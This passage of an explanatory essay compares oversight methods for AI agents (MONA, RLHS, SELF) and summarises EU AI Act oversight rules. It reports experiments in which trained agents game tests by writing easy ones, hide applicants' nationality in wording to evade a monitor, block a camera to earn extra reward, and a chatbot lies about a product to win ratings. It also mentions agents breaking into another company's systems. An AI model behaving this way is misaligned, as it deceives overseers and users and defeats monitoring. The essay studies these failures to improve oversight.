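Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

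Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer would score a thorough set of tests and a very easy set at 0.9 each, because both are correct. The program would later score 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, for totals of 1.5 and 1.9, so it teaches the agent to write easy tests. Under MONA, the agent's choice of tests is rewarded only by the overseer's score. Both sets earn 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer the easy one, even if the overseer doesn't notice that it is too easy.

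Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

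In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year to spare as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with the same finances as having "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

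### What MONA depends on

The third experiment used a gridworld where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the neural network results that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

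But the overseer in that comparison already knew the right behaviour. Heath replaced it with simple overseers that had learned from examples. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, mostly with one run for each setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. We can't tell from the pilot whether MONA would still protect against cheating with a realistic overseer once the agent became competent.

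The protection also depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a fixed copy of the model finished each loan decision, and the agent received approval if the decision turned out well. The agent again learned to put the nationality into its tone, because the copy detected it. Asking better forecasters could cause the same problem, since people betting on the outcome might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

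MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answer to every test. If an AI hands over the complete design of a chemical plant in one step, the overseer has to find any flaw without help from MONA. MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step cheating, but it can't guarantee that an agent won't do it, because the agent might have picked up a habit of cheating before this training began.

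### Giving reviewers hindsight in advance

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took the other approach. Companies often train chatbots with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually give the rating straight after the conversation, when they can only guess how good the advice was, and the chatbot can influence that guess. For example, a shop's chatbot may get a higher rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution.

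Liang and colleagues at Princeton University have the rater judge the conversation only after seeing a simulation of what happens next, in which the customer buys the television and learns that it doesn't have 8K resolution. The simulator works from the television's real features, so the chatbot can't make the outcome look better by lying about them. The rater therefore has the benefit of hindsight before any real customer has bought anything.

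During training, a language model played both the customers and the raters. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and could return the product.

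| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid. People first rated the two chatbots about equally, so a company that looked only at that rating would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

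This is good evidence that hindsight helps when people can easily recognise a bad result. The participants could do so because the researchers told them whether the product met a single requirement. Hindsight would help much less with a product like the single-hose air conditioner, whose owners can be satisfied for years without noticing the fault. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may be inadequate for long processes with complicated causes.

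Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, a single-step hack that MONA can't prevent, but they think that showing overseers the results could encourage multi-step hacks. They cite their loan experiment with the fixed copy as evidence. For future superhuman systems, they would rather use foresight and find other ways to deal with single-step hacks.

Their objection is strong when the agent can plan further ahead than the people who judge the simulated results. It is weaker when a shop's chatbot answers a few questions and the rater can see whether the customer got what they wanted. MONA needs an overseer who can recognise a good plan, while RLHS needs a good simulator and a rater who can recognise a good outcome. Developers may be able to meet only one of these conditions.

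Later work has mostly argued for judging in hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the rewards in RLHF can make a model indifferent to the truth, leading to vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements) as well as flattery. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings given at the moment of use can mislead developers when the consequences come later, and calls for methods that track how people's judgments change.

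*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes SELF, a method that applies hindsight to agents that act and then receive feedback. A "teacher" version of the model reassesses an action using the resulting feedback, and the agent learns to choose as the teacher would, but without the feedback. Farquhar and colleagues would presumably worry about this method too, because the teacher's judgment depends on what happened. Developers can use SELF only where they can let the agent act and learn from its mistakes, so it can't replace advance review of an irreversible action.

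### The cost of refusing what nobody understands

Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because people did not foresee what the move was for. AlphaGo's play would probably have suffered very little from refusing that one move, but it would have suffered more from refusing hundreds of moves that were each slightly better than anything a professional could justify.

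An agent trained this way could still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the result the expert could expect by finishing the task from there. The agent could do better by comparing every available action, including some the expert would not have considered. But it has no reason to learn a plan whose value the expert can't see.

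Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, suppose the reviewer catches every bad plan but also refuses half the good ones because nobody can explain them. The review is then worth 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5, which is still better than refusing everything, and it stays better until the reviewer refuses about 78% of the good plans. But if a bad plan lost only 20 instead of 200, acting without any review would be worth 7, compared with 2.5 for using this reviewer.

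In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time because the risks from those systems were limited. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their advice may still be right for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but it looks less safe for agents that can attack other companies' computers.

Reviewers can save effort by approving some kinds of action in advance. A bank could let its software freeze a suspicious card at once, because a clerk can unfreeze it later, but require a person to approve any payment that the bank could not get back. An agent that asks a mentor only in unfamiliar situations also saves effort. In both cases, someone has to judge correctly which actions are safe to leave unreviewed.

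Competition is harder to deal with. Suppose a rival carries out a plan like the one in the table without reviewing it, and the plan's failure would hurt everyone. A careful company then faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20 from the rival's plan, however well it reviews its own. It may also lose customers while it reviews, which gives it a reason to skip the review and create a second risk. Christiano has guessed that without such competition the problem might be about a third as large. He says some of it would remain because people would still want the benefits of AI as soon as possible.

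### What European law requires

A law can reduce this pressure by imposing the same duties on every company. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can choose not to use them in a particular case, disregard, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

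These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

People who can reverse an output cannot always reverse its effects. A bank employee can overturn a mortgage refusal in a minute, but if the seller has already sold the house to someone else, the applicant has still lost it. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 lets people intervene but does not require them to approve each output before it takes effect.

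Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, as will monitors built on the same model.
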